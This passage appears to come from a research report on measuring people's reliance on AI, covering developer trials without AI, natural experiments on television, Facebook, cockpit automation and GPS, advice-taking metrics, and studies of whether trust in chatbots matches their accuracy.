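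METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because expectations and pay both changed between the trials, nobody can say how many of the missing developers would have come back for $150.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR considers these problems less severe than the selection of people and tasks, but time records will become less accurate as more developers run several agents at once.

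### Other ways to make the comparison

METR is considering six alternatives. Three of them keep a group that works without AI:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.** More people would probably comply. The cost per hour could rise, and a few intense days may not resemble ordinary work.
- **Fixed tasks.** If METR chooses the tasks, developers can't hold any back. The trial would then lose one of its main strengths, which was that people did work they had chosen themselves.
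- **Assigning whole developers to one condition.** Each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. This removes much of the problem with tasks, but METR expects it to make the refusals worse, and it would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

The other options don't require anyone to give up AI. METR could study records of real work, such as public code on GitHub, where Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits, but such records don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. It could use better questionnaires, perhaps with time-use studies, though the questionnaires would still have the weaknesses of self-report. It is also building tests of what agents can do alone, but these measure the agents rather than the people who rely on them.

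Even if everyone assigned to work without AI did so, such a trial would resolve only part of the question about reliance. A programmer who puts AI aside for an afternoon after using it for two years is not equivalent to one who never had it. Comparing that afternoon with one spent using AI measures how much the tool helps now, but not whether the programmer's own ability has changed.

The refusals are themselves worth recording, since unwillingness to work without AI is a fairly direct sign of reliance. A baseline study could randomly assign people to be offered either $50 or $150 an hour to work without AI, make all the offers in the same month, and count how many in each group accept. Repeating the offers in later years, with the pay adjusted for inflation, would show whether people had come to require more money to give up AI.

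## Earlier technologies measured before and after adoption

Comparison groups also disappeared as television, Facebook, cockpit automation and satellite navigation each reached most of the people who could use them. Researchers who later studied how these technologies had changed people had very different amounts of evidence from before adoption.

### A town without television

By the time psychologists took an interest in television's effects on viewers, nearly everyone in North America was watching it. Tannis MacBeth Williams, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, feared it was too late to study people without it. Then she heard of a town in her province where mountains blocked the signal, and learned that broadcasts would reach it before the end of 1973. Within months she put together a team and took the first measurements. *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a comic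 by McMillen, tells this story, and a former research assistant on the project has called it very accurate.

The team called the town Notel. Its 658 residents had petitioned for television, and many already owned sets. They were unusually good subjects because they had not chosen to go without television. Canadian television was 21 years old by then, so it was far too late to take a baseline in most of the country, but the team could still take one in Notel.

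Williams also measured two comparison towns. Unitel received one Canadian channel throughout, and Multitel received that channel and three American networks. The team returned to all three towns about two years after television reached Notel. In Joy's *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (1978), observers watched 120 children in school playgrounds in each period and recorded physical and verbal aggression. Aggression rose significantly in Notel and did not change significantly in the other towns. Ratings by teachers and classmates generally agreed with the observers' records.

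Television seemed to affect some mental abilities and not others. Harrison (1977), in *The relationship between television viewing and school children's performance*, tested 443 children across the two periods. Some were the original children, now older, and others were new children in the grades the first group had been in, so that changes due to age would not be mistaken for effects of television. Harrison found no link between television and vocabulary, copying patterns with blocks, or thinking of meanings for abstract drawings, but television had a negative effect on thinking of unusual uses for ordinary objects.

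The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the Notel children's ability to generate ideas had dropped to the level of children in the towns that already had television. A researcher who first arrived in 1975 would therefore have found similar scores in all three towns, much like the hypothetical groups of AI users who score the same in 2034.

The study's main weakness is that only one town gained television. The comparison towns make it unlikely that a province-wide change explains the results, but neither they nor observations of more children in Notel could rule out a cause peculiar to that town, such as a new head teacher who was bad at keeping order.

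It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Joy thought the most likely cause of the aggression was the excitement of an unfamiliar medium, which would probably fade. But Joy still expected the aggression to continue, because children learn from television that aggression is acceptable and works. A third round of measurements some years later could have tested this.

Preston (1987), in *Review of: The Impact of Television*, called the research excellent and predicted that Williams's book would become a classic. Later writers may have relied on it too heavily as a result. The economist Olken notes that when Robert Putnam argued in 2000 that television weakens community life, Williams's study was the only one he used to establish a causal link. Olken instead compared Javanese villages with better and worse reception, and found that each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social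 groups. Because he used many villages, an unusual event in one of them would affect the result much less.

### Facebook and a survey that was already running

Facebook did not exist in 2003, so nobody could have designed a baseline for it then. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could still study its arrival almost two decades later because the American College Health Association had been surveying students twice a year about their health, including depression. The questions stayed the same from spring 2000 to spring 2008.

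The researchers also needed some students to have Facebook while others did not. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and then opened to other colleges in groups, admitting only people with an email address from a listed college. The general public could not join until September 2006. For any semester in between, Braghieri and colleagues could use difference-in-differences again, comparing the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at the same time at colleges that did not have it yet. Staggered adoption can replace a purpose-built baseline if someone was already measuring the relevant outcome for other reasons.

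To do this, the researchers had to know when each of 775 colleges got access to Facebook. Earlier studies had published the dates for the first 100. For the other 675, the researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which had saved Facebook's front page every day and a half on average. That page listed the colleges Facebook had opened to. In autumn 2005 Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive rarely saved, so the usable dates end then.

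Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, based on more than 430,000 survey responses. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to an increase of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a starting level of 25%. The survey had no questions about social media, so they could not tell which students had an account. This limitation was less serious because, by September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had an average of 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates.

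Elite universities got Facebook first, and community colleges tended to get it last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, considers this nonrandom order a serious problem. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as the effect that the study attributes to it.

The method subtracts any fixed gap, but groups that start at different levels may not change by the same number of points. Suppose, with invented figures, that depression rises by a tenth everywhere for some unrelated reason. An early college goes from 30% to 33% and a late one from 20% to 22%:

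(33 − 30) − (22 − 20) = 1

The calculation attributes to Facebook a point that Facebook did not cause. A comparison of frequent AI users with people who hardly use AI could produce the same error.

When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group of colleges, the estimated effect of Facebook fell from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, too imprecise to rule out zero. Eckles accepts that the two estimates are statistically compatible. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had the longest exposure and possibly the most vulnerable students, so leaving it out could make the effect look too small. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. This makes it more believable that Facebook had some effect, but the size of the estimate still depends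 heavily on which colleges are included.

Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who noticed that plots of the effect over time showed a clear effect with newer statistical methods but not with the method that was standard until recently. Older methods can go wrong when an effect grows with exposure, because they compare colleges just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. The newer analysis was possible only because the health association had kept the individual answers as well as the averages.

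### Pilots and drivers without earlier scores

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising automation, so they seem ideal for studying skill atrophy. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, switched off parts of the automation and scored their mistakes. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

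The 16 pilots still flew well by hand. During arrivals without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed off course on only 1 of 48 assignments, though just two said they ever practised this way. They were much worse at keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning.

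Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare with these, so they could not tell whether automation had worn away the pilots' navigation skills. All 16 pilots said on a questionnaire that they had received considerable training in conventional navigation, but their answers don't show how many mistakes they made at the time. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, and it used an airport unfamiliar to most participants and a copilot who offered no advice. The Polish colonoscopy study could report a fall in detection rates because it had rates from before the doctors used AI.

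Atrophy is still a plausible explanation, partly because of a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Four months without flying differs from years of flying with a computer, but the pattern is strikingly similar. A baseline that tested only hand flying would have missed most of the problem in both studies.

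Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, with a correlation of 0.56. Hours of use may therefore be a poor measure of exposure to AI unless researchers also record how closely people follow what the system is doing.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) also had to reconstruct exposure. They interviewed 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to estimate each driver's lifetime hours of satellite navigation use. The drivers then searched for objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Those with more lifetime hours noticed fewer landmarks and drew worse maps, among other differences, but the relationship was weak. It was statistically significant on five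 of eleven measures, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.26 in size, which account for about 4% to 7% of the variation between people. Recall errors may have hidden a stronger relationship or otherwise distorted it.

Poor navigation may also lead people to use satellite navigation more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But in their data, those ratings were a poor guide to ability. The ratings were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the main test of spatial memory. Poor navigators could therefore have relied on the device without rating themselves as poor. *How is GPS used?* also cites later research in which people who depended more on satellite navigation did report a worse sense of direction.

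Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back. They had not planned a retest at the start, and many participants, mostly students, had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 returned. Those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime declined most on several measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one of them. The confidence interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost negligible, and the researchers warn against strong conclusions. Even so, they had each person's starting score, which the interviews could not supply. Asking for consent and lasting contact details at the first session would have taken little effort and might have kept many more of the 50.

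### Why chatbots are harder to study than Facebook

The Facebook study could reconstruct a baseline from before adoption because an independent survey existed, colleges got access at different times, and records of those dates survived. These conditions hold much less well for chatbots.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and people in most countries could sign up at once. Some started years later than others, but they mostly chose when to start, whereas students at colleges that got Facebook late could not have joined early. Many Americans who have still never used a chatbot could presumably have used one if they had wanted to, unlike the residents of Notel, who could not get television before it reached their town.

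It is hard to establish when people started using AI, even for those who did. An account history shows when someone opened a ChatGPT account, but not when AI summaries first appeared in their search results or when their employer's software first included an assistant. Many people would not have noticed these changes when they happened.

Some outcomes are recorded regardless of what happens with AI. Schools test mathematics, and health surveys include questions about mood. The people who run routine surveys have less reason to test whether someone can judge how serious a headache is or spot a chatbot's wrong answer. Records also stop being comparable when the questions change, as they did in the student health survey after spring 2008.

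### Where access to AI still varies

Some organisations and governments have controlled access to AI, and these exceptions could still serve as natural experiments.

Employer rollouts are probably the most useful. A company that gives an assistant to one department in March and another in September has a record of the dates and often of the work. But it may start with its keenest department, which is the same problem as starting with elite universities. Choosing the order by lottery would avoid this. Staff may also have used chatbots privately before the rollout. Low take-up would hide effects too. If 20% of a department uses the assistant and those users' unaided performance falls by 5 points, the department's average falls by only 1.

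School rules on AI vary between places and change on known dates, so researchers could compare exam results under different rules. New York City's public schools, for example, blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. But students could still use chatbots at home, so such a comparison would measure the effect of the rule, which may be much smaller than the effect of using AI.

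National blocks cover more people. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after a dispute with the data protection authority. That is long enough to see whether people work more slowly when they lose a tool, but probably too short for a skill to fade or recover. Some people will also have bypassed the block. Longer restrictions are weaker evidence about AI in general if people can use a local chatbot instead.

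Agents offer a better opportunity, because many employers and schools have not yet decided who gets them and when. Researchers can easily record the dates as access begins, but may struggle to find them later. Facebook happened to publish its list on a front page that an archive was saving, whereas a company that introduces agents department by department is more likely to announce them in internal emails, which no public archive keeps.

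## Measuring how far people follow AI advice

A company's records can show when a department got an AI assistant, but not whether anyone followed its advice. Psychologists have a standard way to measure this, which predates chatbots by decades and works for both human and AI advisors.

### First answer, advice, final answer

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes the procedure. A person estimates an unknown quantity, then sees an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers usually score the result as the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moved:

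weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Say a city official expects 100 applications to a grant programme. An AI system forecasts 140, and the official settles on 130:

(130 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means the official adopted it completely. The score doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice was wise, so researchers also have to separate correct from incorrect advice.

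If the official had also expected 140, the formula would divide by zero. The advice might still have made the official more certain, but a researcher can detect that only by asking about confidence before and after the advice. Small gaps can also produce extreme scores. When the advice is 140, an official who starts at 139 and ends at 142 scores 3. Researchers often leave out such cases and cap the scores at 0 and 1, but setting negative scores to 0 hides people who move away from the advice. That reaction could become more common if some people turn against AI.

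The method of averaging can matter even more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for a city with advice from a workplace AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had chosen all the advice in advance and only described it as coming from these sources. They calculated its weight in two ways:

| Advisor | Average of each person's scores | One weight fitted to all forecasts |
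|---|---|---|
| Workplace AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The fitted weight depends mostly on cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. Suppose someone moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away, and 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away. The scores for the two cases are 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.79. The human expert therefore ranks first by one method and the workplace AI by the other, although the sample is too small to establish either ranking. If one wave of a study published only averages and a later wave only fitted weights, reliance on the workplace AI could seem to rise from 0.38 to 0.65 even though nobody's behaviour had changed. A baseline study should keep the first answer, the advice and the final answer for every case, so that later researchers can recalculate the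 score.

It should also include people who answer twice without seeing any advice, since some will change their minds on a second look. The forecasting experiment had no such group.

Confidence is also worth recording because people who lose confidence in themselves may follow AI more, even if their opinion of AI stays the same. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at photographs and judged how likely each person was to be over 21. An extra 10 points of confidence in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about 0.03 less weight on the AI's recommendation, while an extra 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy was associated with about 0.03 more. These results are correlational.

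### Yes-or-no choices

The woman with the headache can only call her doctor or wait, so her answer can't move partway toward the AI's. For choices like this, researchers use the switch rate, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines as the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's.

The measured rate at which people follow AI advice depends on which cases researchers count. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply a switch rate of about 29% among disagreements but 10% among all cases. If people disagreed with AI half as often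 in 2034, the 10% would fall to about 5% even if they were just as willing to switch. Counting only disagreements avoids this problem, though a study will need more cases as disagreements become rarer.

The switch rate also ignores partial movement. If someone in the 2024 symptom study first chose self-care and then moved to an option between that and the ambulance the chatbot recommended, the switch rate would count this as no change. For ordered options, a better measure is the number of steps between the person's first and final choices.

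### When people never form a first answer

Many people open a chatbot before they have formed an opinion. A study can still measure the chatbot's influence by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't, as Shaw and Nave (2026) did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

The study used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. The chatbot gave a short explanation in both cases.

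| Condition | Opened the chat | Followed the AI after opening it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 45.8% |
| AI gave the right answer | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| AI gave the wrong answer | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

The accuracy figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without access, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

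Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool, such as a calculator, to help with their own reasoning. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

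Giving the chatbot's answer doesn't prove that someone failed to think, however. The wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and some participants would have given them without help. The group without AI makes it possible to estimate how many. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles for which people didn't open it, the whole fall came from the 52.8% for which they did:

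(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

By this rough calculation, in about 27 of every 100 consultations, wrong advice led people to miss a question they would otherwise have answered correctly. They gave the chatbot's answer in about 80, but in most of the other 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway. A study that counted only how often people followed the chatbot would overstate its influence about threefold.

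This also partly explains why the 80% differs so much from the 20% in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Their figure covers only people who had first given the correct answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's includes people who had the same wrong answer in mind or none at all. The tasks also differed, and Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask the AI.

People also followed the chatbot's wrong advice less often when they had pay and feedback tied to their answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice in 42% of consultations, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A baseline study should keep both the same in every wave.

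According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven puzzles can't establish that, and ordinary chatbots get such puzzles wrong far less than half the time. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments more modestly, as a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of how people use AI. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

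### Advice that people act on weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people change anything in their lives because of AI, which puzzles don't show. The researchers ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults through an online platform. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area of their life. Most then discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o (the 13 May 2024 version) for 20 minutes.

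The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. This produced eight versions. A ninth, control group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

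Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small effect with a plausible range from almost nothing to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because commercial chatbots may have months of conversations to draw on. Neither of the other two changes made a reliable difference.

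The control chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange. The 59.5% is therefore the share of people who reported following advice about hobbies, and it doesn't show what people would have done without advice. The 16-point gap measures how much more often people reported following advice after one kind of conversation than after the other. It doesn't measure how much AI advice changed their behavior.

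Part of the gap may come from the amount of advice, since the chatbot gave more of it in conversations about personal problems. Suppose someone receives five suggestions and has a 25% chance of acting on each, independently of the others. The chance of acting on at least one is:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

A person who usually ignores AI advice could truthfully report having followed some. A baseline study should therefore list the AI's suggestions and ask about each one separately.

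People may also have done things they were going to do anyway. Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so, but some of them may have had the same plan beforehand. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is hard to explain if the chatbot was only repeating their plans. A future trial could settle this by asking people, before they talk to the chatbot, what they plan to do. It could also ask someone similar to a participant, who never saw that participant's advice, whether they had done the same things.

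All the figures are self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. If both groups exaggerated equally, the gap between them would be more trustworthy than either percentage. Some actions, such as making a doctor's appointment or applying for a job, leave a record that participants could agree to share. Checking even a small sample of these records in each wave would show whether participants had started to exaggerate more or less.

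The trial also can't show how readily people follow bad advice, because a separate AI model checked every message and blocked those it considered harmful, and only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. As for whether the advice helped, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed a hobby, but the groups did not differ reliably at the follow-up.

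### What to record in every wave

In the Security Institute's trial, 73.0% of people who discussed a health problem followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the gap between health and careers was statistically reliable. All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different basis, and the gaps between topics are more informative than the rates themselves. If people start asking about health more often and careers less often, the overall rate could rise even if nobody became more willing to follow advice.

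Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between the stakes of advice and whether people followed it. People followed even high-stakes advice at a rate above 60%. The researchers had GPT-4o grade the stakes by how consequential the action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. OpenAI is retiring that model, and a different one might grade the same advice differently. Researchers should keep the text of the advice so that one grader can assess every wave together.

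To learn whether people already have an opinion, a study can ask them what they would do and how sure they are before they open a chatbot, with "I don't know yet" as an option. But the question may prompt people to form an opinion they would not otherwise have had. To protect critical thinking, Shaw recommends in Dolan's article that people form an answer before consulting AI, so asking for one could reduce the reliance that researchers want to measure. Asking only a random half of participants would show how much the question changes their behavior.

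**Whether the person asked at all.** People who would follow AI advice may not bother to get it. In part of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal assistant's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when they had 10 seconds to type four characters, but in 20% when they had 8 seconds to type ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it and three always did. As companies build AI into more products, people will need less effort to get advice, and many may rely on it more without giving any single piece of advice more weight. A study that always displays the advice would miss this change.

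**Other sources.** *Seeking advice* points out that people can respond to advice by looking for more of it, as well as by accepting or rejecting it. If the woman with the headache asks a chatbot and then a pharmacist, and both tell her to call her doctor, a study that recorded only the chatbot's advice would attribute her call entirely to the chatbot. Participants should report whom they asked, in what order and what each source recommended. A fall in the share of people who consult anyone else would itself be a sign of growing reliance on AI.

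People might come to follow all advice more readily, whoever gives it, so studies of AI advice also need a human advisor for comparison. The forecasting experiment compared AI with a human expert, but each advisor appeared with different tasks and in a fixed order, so the tasks may explain any difference. A better design would show everyone the same advice and randomly label it as coming from an AI system or a person.

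Real advisors also differ in quality, and newer AI models don't always give better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated AI advice on everyday well-being above the most popular human advice from Reddit, but they preferred GPT-4o's advice to that of the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure. Keeping the advisor fixed prevents such differences from being mistaken for changes in how far people follow advice.

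Suppose people receive the same advice in 2026 and 2034, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. If the weight they give it rose from 0.40 to 0.55 under the AI label and from 0.40 to 0.50 under the human label, people would have become more willing to take advice in general, and only 0.05 of the 0.15 rise under the AI label would be specific to AI.

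## Measuring whether trust matches the system's accuracy

If people follow AI advice more in 2034 than in 2026, they may have become less careful, or they may have noticed that the advice got better. To tell which, researchers need to know both how often people followed the advice and how often it was right.

### What a trust survey leaves out

For the Oxford Internet Institute report *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. On health, 67% said they trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 97% for experts, 82% for online search and 19% for social media. Trust in chatbots was similar for elections (63%), legal matters (69%), climate change (70%) and public services (71%), but lower for personal relationships (38%).

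These figures can't show whether people trust chatbots too much or too little, because Enock and Margetts did not measure how often chatbots answer such questions correctly. Suppose chatbots were right about 95% of questions on public services and 70% of legal ones. People who trusted them equally on both would be badly calibrated on at least one. The percentage of people who trust chatbots also can't be compared directly with the percentage of answers that are correct. If 67% of people trusted chatbots on health and chatbots got 67% of health questions right, the match would not show that people's trust was well calibrated.

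The accuracy figure also has to come from the same task as the trust measure. In the 2024 symptom study, chatbots working alone named a relevant condition far more often than people using them did. So someone who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" may trust it too little to diagnose a written case but too much to diagnose them in conversation.

Enock and Margetts found that use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds that a weekly user trusted chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. These users may have learned from experience that chatbots are usually right, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more. Measuring the chatbots' accuracy would show whether weekly users or other people judged them more correctly, but not which explanation is right.

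The survey is still a good baseline for attitudes, because the questions and anonymised answers are public. Its sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but came from an online platform whose members volunteer for studies. About 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

Asking people about reliance instead of trust helps only a little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

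### The gap between belief and accuracy

The simplest measure of trust calibration subtracts how often the AI is right from how often people think it is right:

calibration gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy

If people think a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 tax questions correctly, but it answers 75 correctly, the gap between trust and accuracy is +15 points. Averaging the gaps can hide individual errors, though. If one person estimates 100, another estimates 60 and the truth is 80, the average gap is zero although both are wrong by 20 points. A baseline should therefore keep each person's estimate.

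Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, measured a similar gap three times over about six months. Their participants were students and staff at a German technical university, who tried the same four mathematics problems in each wave. The easiest was 20% of 150. The hardest was to choose how much of two products to make for the highest profit, within limits on production. Participants who consulted ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The results for the hardest problem were:

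| Wave | Thought it was correct | Could prove it, they said | Correct answers | Gap between belief and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 66.7% | 10 of 20 (50.0%) | +13.6 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 63.6% | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | +34.6 points |
| 3 | 93.8% | 80.0% | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | +46.0 points |

Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7% over the same period. Taken at face value, the results show that people became much more confident while still getting about half the answers wrong. In the third wave, many people planned to make 80 units of one product and 20 of the other, when making 100 of the first would have earned more.

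The study is far too weak to establish this. It had no comparison group, and its waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers from one campus. Some people left while others joined, so a change may only mean that different people answered. The share of participants who felt generally able to verify AI answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%, probably from 13 of 20 people to 13 of 22.

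The belief and accuracy figures used to calculate the gap also come from different groups of people. According to a companion paper, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), the belief figures cover only those who consulted ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures cover everyone who tried the problem. On the hardest problem in the third wave, about 14 of the 23 participants consulted ChatGPT, and 11 of the 23 were correct. Between 2 and 11 of the 14 who consulted it could therefore have been correct, so the gap for that group could be anywhere from about 15 to 80 points.

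A table in both papers also lists accuracy in that wave as 13.0% and the gap as +80.8 points, but the papers' own counts give an accuracy of 47.8%. Anyone with each person's answers could correct the figure and calculate the gap for ChatGPT users alone.

### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A person may know that a chatbot is right 80% of the time without knowing which of its answers to reject. To measure how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers record how often they accept the AI's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.

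The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") combines the two. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats the person as judging how convincing each answer looks and accepting those above some threshold. Right answers look more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. The index d′ is the distance between the averages, in standard deviations, and a second number, c, gives the position of the threshold. The usual formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are:

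d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative c means they tend to accept whatever the AI offers, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

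Suppose people accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones:

d′ = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

c = −½ × (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90

Now suppose that the AI improves and the people stay exactly the same:

| Share of all cases | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72% | 85.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14% | 3.5% |
| All answers accepted | 86% | 89% |

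A researcher who recorded only total acceptance would wrongly conclude that people had come to rely on AI slightly more. If they recorded only accepted errors, they would see a fall of three quarters and might wrongly conclude that people had become much more careful.

Storing d′ alone wouldn't be enough either. People who accept 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones have a d′ of 0.77, almost the same as in the example, but they accept half as many wrong answers. A baseline has to include both conditional rates and the AI's accuracy, because later researchers can calculate totals and indices from these three numbers but can't recover the numbers from a total or an index.

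### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following good AI advice and rejecting bad advice, but they disagree about how to count it. A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying these combinations in the 22 studies they reviewed.

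Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Suppose the woman with the headache plans to wait, a chatbot wrongly tells her that waiting is safe, and she waits. Under the traditional view, this is overreliance, although she would have waited anyway.

Ten others used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. These leave her case out, for the reason given in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023): when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't clearly show reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions case by case, and in words they are:

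- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view, which sorts all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

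For yes-or-no questions, Schemmer's measures are the same two conditional rates, restricted to disagreements. In the ten datasets from Berger and colleagues, RAIR was 34% and RSR was 80%, so when people disagreed with wrong advice, they switched to it 20% of the time. The review's formula for overreliance divides by all disagreements, including those where the AI was right. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, this formula gives about 8% for the same data, and the figure would fall further if the AI improved. Two studies of the same behaviour could therefore report overreliance of 20% and 8% because they used different formulas.

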